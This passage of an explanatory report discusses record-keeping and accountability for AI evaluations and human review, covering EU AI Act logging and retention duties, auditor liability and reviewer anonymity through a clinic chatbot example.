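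The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could earn full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. The sample is also old, and some evaluators have since become more open about their terms, as Transluce was about its work at OpenAI. Still, the Gujarat experiment showed that payment can strongly affect what auditors find, so reports should disclose it.

All four formats mainly describe tests of models. The clinic could use one to publish its overall results, but it would still need its own record of who passed answer 4,817 and who phoned the patient.

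### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate (European Commission, *Article 12*). The technical documentation must include test logs and test reports, signed and dated by the people responsible, and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate (European Commission, *Annex IV*).

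The Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses it. If the clinic buys its model from a software company, the clinic is the deployer.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months |
| Technical documentation, including test reports | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
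| Quality management documents and certification decisions | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

The ten-year rule is in *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the text. The six-month rule for providers is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, and the six-month rule for deployers is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws can require longer periods, and rules on medical records may well require them for the clinic's replies to patients.

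None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. The clinic's model could fall under either date, or neither if it only handles appointments and general information.

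Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so companies can't yet rely on them to show that their logs and tests are good enough.

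Six months is a short time to keep logs that a medical complaint may depend on. If the patient with the sore knee is harmed in October and a lawyer asks for the logs in May, the clinic could have lawfully deleted them, unless another law required it to keep them. The signed pre-release test reports would still exist, but they wouldn't show what happened on 14 October. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can impose fines up to five years after an infringement. It can also order a company to preserve its data, but the order can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

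The logging rule also concerns the AI system more than the people who check it. Article 12 requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The clinic would need competent human oversight, but Article 12 alone wouldn't require it to store the nurse's verdict and reason. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises deployers to keep such evidence anyway. It warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control" and asks for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

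### Who answers for a wrong verdict?

The nurse should answer for a careless verdict if the nurse had the information, training and time to reach a better one. But if the clinic asks one nurse to read all 10,000 answers in a 160-hour month, the nurse has less than 58 seconds for each answer, and a careful reading takes six minutes. When the nurse misses the bleeding risk, the clinic can blame the person whose name is beside "pass", although the manager who set the workload made such mistakes almost certain.

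The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Naming the reviewer can make this worse if the record contains nothing else. The record should therefore also include how much time the clinic allowed for the review, whether the reviewer could stop the reply, any objection the reviewer raised, and who overruled it.

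The organisation using an automated scorer should answer first for its verdicts, because it chose the judge, the rubric and the pass threshold. The head of quality who approved the set-up should be able to explain why it had no criterion for drug interactions. The judge's developer may share the blame if it falsely described the model's abilities, but the clinic can't tell the patient that the software made the decision.

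An editor answers for the choice of reviewers, the handling of conflicts of interest and the decision itself. Reviewers only advise, so an editor who ignores a reviewer's report of a dangerous error can't blame the reviewer. Neither of them could be expected to find a fraud that was visible only in files they never received. A journal usually answers for a flawed paper by publishing a correction or retraction, which helps later readers but doesn't compensate anyone who acted on the paper.

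In finance, a client can sue an auditor for negligence, but others who relied on the audit opinion have often found it harder. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender that had no contract with the auditor could sue for fraud but couldn't recover losses caused by negligence. Some later courts have made it easier for outsiders to recover losses. This matters for AI audits because patients and the public rely on the opinion but are almost never the client.

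Liability also affects which questions auditors are willing to answer. NTIA reports that one respondent to its consultation wanted AI audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, since auditors might be liable for false assurance. An auditor can safely answer whether a clinician opened a response before the server sent it, but not whether the service is safe, which is what the patient wants to know. If auditors fear lawsuits too much, they may offer narrow opinions that nobody combines into an answer about whether the service is safe.

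Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided they follow established practice. They want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable. A sensible rule would hold auditors responsible for work they claimed to have done but skipped or did badly, but not for every fault they missed. An injured patient could then use the working papers to show that the auditor never opened the logs, and a careful auditor could use them as a defence.

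### Can reviewers stay anonymous?

Naming reviewers publicly can expose them to harassment or retaliation. A junior researcher may hesitate to criticise a famous author, and a nurse may hesitate to fail an answer from a system the clinic's director bought. But if nobody can identify the reviewer, nobody can check for a conflict of interest or ask for an explanation.

Stable codes solve much of this. In the clinic's record, H-12 is always the same nurse, and someone outside the nurse's line of management holds the list of names. An auditor can see that H-12 passed three other dangerous answers about blood thinners without knowing who H-12 is. The auditor couldn't see that pattern if the record identified each reviewer only as "a nurse". The clinic should set out in advance who may open the list and when, for example a regulator investigating serious harm.

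For published audits, Staufer and colleagues suggest describing the auditors' backgrounds anonymously and as a group. This can protect anonymity in a team of 20 but not in a panel of three, where naming a specialty identifies the auditor if the clinic has only one haematologist. A group description also can't show that a particular auditor used to work for the company being audited, so whoever oversees the audit needs the individual declarations.

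Openness can also make reviewers less candid in what they record. Some respondents told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. Companies have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible that a nurse who expects patients to read every comment would write "could be clearer" instead of "this could kill someone". The clinic could keep the blunt comments in a confidential file that regulators can open and reviewers can't alter. It could then publish the number of failures and what it did about them.

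The patient has a claim to privacy too. The record for answer 4,817 contains a health question and a medicine, and removing the name may not be enough to hide who the patient is if the question mentions a rare illness or a small village. The clinic can give auditors supervised access to the original and publish a reworded version. The patient should also be able to see the original, including the reasons for each verdict, because the patient has the most cause to contest them.
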